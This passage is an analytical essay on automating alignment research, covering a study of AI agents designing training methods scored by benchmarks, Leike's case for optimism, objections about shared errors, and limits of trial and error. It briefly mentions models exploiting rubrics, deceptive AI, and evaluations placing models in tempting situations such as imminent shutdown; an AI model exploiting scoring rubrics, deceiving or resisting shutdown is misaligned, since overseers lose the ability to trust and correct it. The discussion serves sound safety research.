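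Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a proposed training method, trained a model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then received the score and the other agents' results, and tried again.

Each benchmark score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If training raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 and the maximum is 1, the method has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't do well by ignoring a difficult benchmark. The program also disqualified any method that clearly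 damaged the model's general abilities.

The best method for each behaviour beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better in almost every comparison in separate conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

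The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, giving them up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not affect how well they did. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

Chen and colleagues say this was not a fair contest, because the people never saw their scores and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good, and random error typically moved each score by 0.03, the top score would be about 0.08 too high. The unseen benchmark makes luck an unlikely explanation for the main result, but it doesn't remove this advantage over the human ideas.

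The researchers chose these ten behaviours partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tasks where human judgement is flawed, and explain that a benchmark defines success here. This was a sensible way to automate research safely, but it subjects the study to the same selection as AlphaFold and AlphaGo. The study provides good evidence about alignment research that has a benchmark, but very little about conceptual alignment research. People had also done the conceptual work beforehand by deciding what deception is and how to test for it.

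### Leike's case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, developers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could read and understand the model's work, because it would be in their own field and at about their own level. If people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

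Leike thinks this is close for two reasons. First, models have become better behaved as they have become more capable. Anthropic measures this by having an AI agent put a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, while another model grades the tested model's behavior. By this measure, the Claude models of September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those of May. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available. Second, AI already does much of the research. Claude writes almost all of his team's research code, and in an informal poll managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep AI assistance.

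Leike concedes that automated alignment research is one of the hard fuzzy tasks on which his team has made little progress. He expects to get around this by turning more of the field into measurable problems. In one line of work, a weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers measure the "performance gap recovered". If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one would reach 80% with perfect labels but reaches 72% with the weak ones, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60%. Where no such measure exists, he suggests writing a rubric, letting the models exploit it and improving it until it is hard to exploit.

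Researchers need correct labels to calculate the performance gap recovered, so they can only use it on questions that somebody can already answer. They then have to assume that what worked on those questions will also work on questions nobody can answer.

Leike has several ideas for coping without scientific taste, which Hassabis said in February was probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic. Developers could train models on examples of good taste. They could also let a model try many projects, including ones an experienced researcher would have rejected, then pick out the interesting findings and have other models replicate them. Leike adds that decisions of taste take very little of his team's time. These decisions may matter more than the time spent on them suggests, since a poor choice of project can waste months of work.

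The most substantial objection, made in a reply to the essay, was that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, whereas researchers that are all copies of one model would make the same mistakes. Replication would then help less than Leike expects, because it catches accidental errors but not shared ones. The reply added that research involves fuzzy decisions throughout, down to what to put on a graph, so nobody could check them separately. Leike accepted that shared errors were a worry, but expected people to keep checking the important results for some time and thought most of the small decisions didn't matter much.

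That answer depends on whether people can recognise the important results and judge them correctly. As Carlsmith points out, researchers already disagree about which human-written alignment research is good, so being able to read a paper isn't enough to judge it. Leike's best evidence also concerns current behaviour, which is less contested. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, accepts that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also says that more capable models have scored better on several measures of alignment, but argues that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes.

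### Iteration and argument

People made decisions without independent judges long before AI existed. Governments reform pensions, firms choose strategies and philosophers assess each other's arguments, often with tolerable results. An optimist could reasonably argue that requiring a clear score is too strict, because trial and error and criticism usually reveal mistakes eventually.

Bowkis and colleagues accept much of this for science. Physics progressed despite many bad individual judgements. For example, Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually ended physicists' belief in an aether that carried light. This kind of correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test. In a 2015 study, researchers repeated 100 published psychology experiments. Only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

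Alignment research has also benefited from time. Carlsmith notes that some worries about deceptive AI were purely speculative at first and became testable once models could deceive. Conceptual work may therefore only need to guide research until experiments are possible.

Trial and error works only if people can see their mistakes and survive them. Pension reform mostly allows for this. If a government sets the pension age too high, voters will complain and the next government can lower it, though that comes too late for workers who died before they could retire. Business strategy also allows for it across the economy as a whole, because badly run firms fail and others take their customers. A failed nuclear strategy may leave no chance to try again. Bowkis and colleagues see the safety of very powerful AI the same way, since a company could release a system wrongly assessed as safe before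 anyone found the error. After a failed training run, by contrast, the company loses some money and tries again.

The optimist's record has a selection problem as well. People know that argument corrected a field because they can now see that the old view was wrong. If a field adopted a wrong view and nobody ever found out, it would look today like a field whose experts were right all along. Persistent disagreement in philosophy and politics shows that argument has not settled many questions there, but it can't show how often agreement elsewhere is mistaken.

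Argument may still be more useful with AI help than without it, and researchers can test that. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts problems that only experts can judge unaided, then measuring how much various kinds of AI assistance improve the non-experts' verdicts. They also suggest using finished research projects that a model has never seen. Like Carlsmith's string theory experiment, these designs need someone who already knows the answer, so they can test the methods only up to the level of the best human experts.
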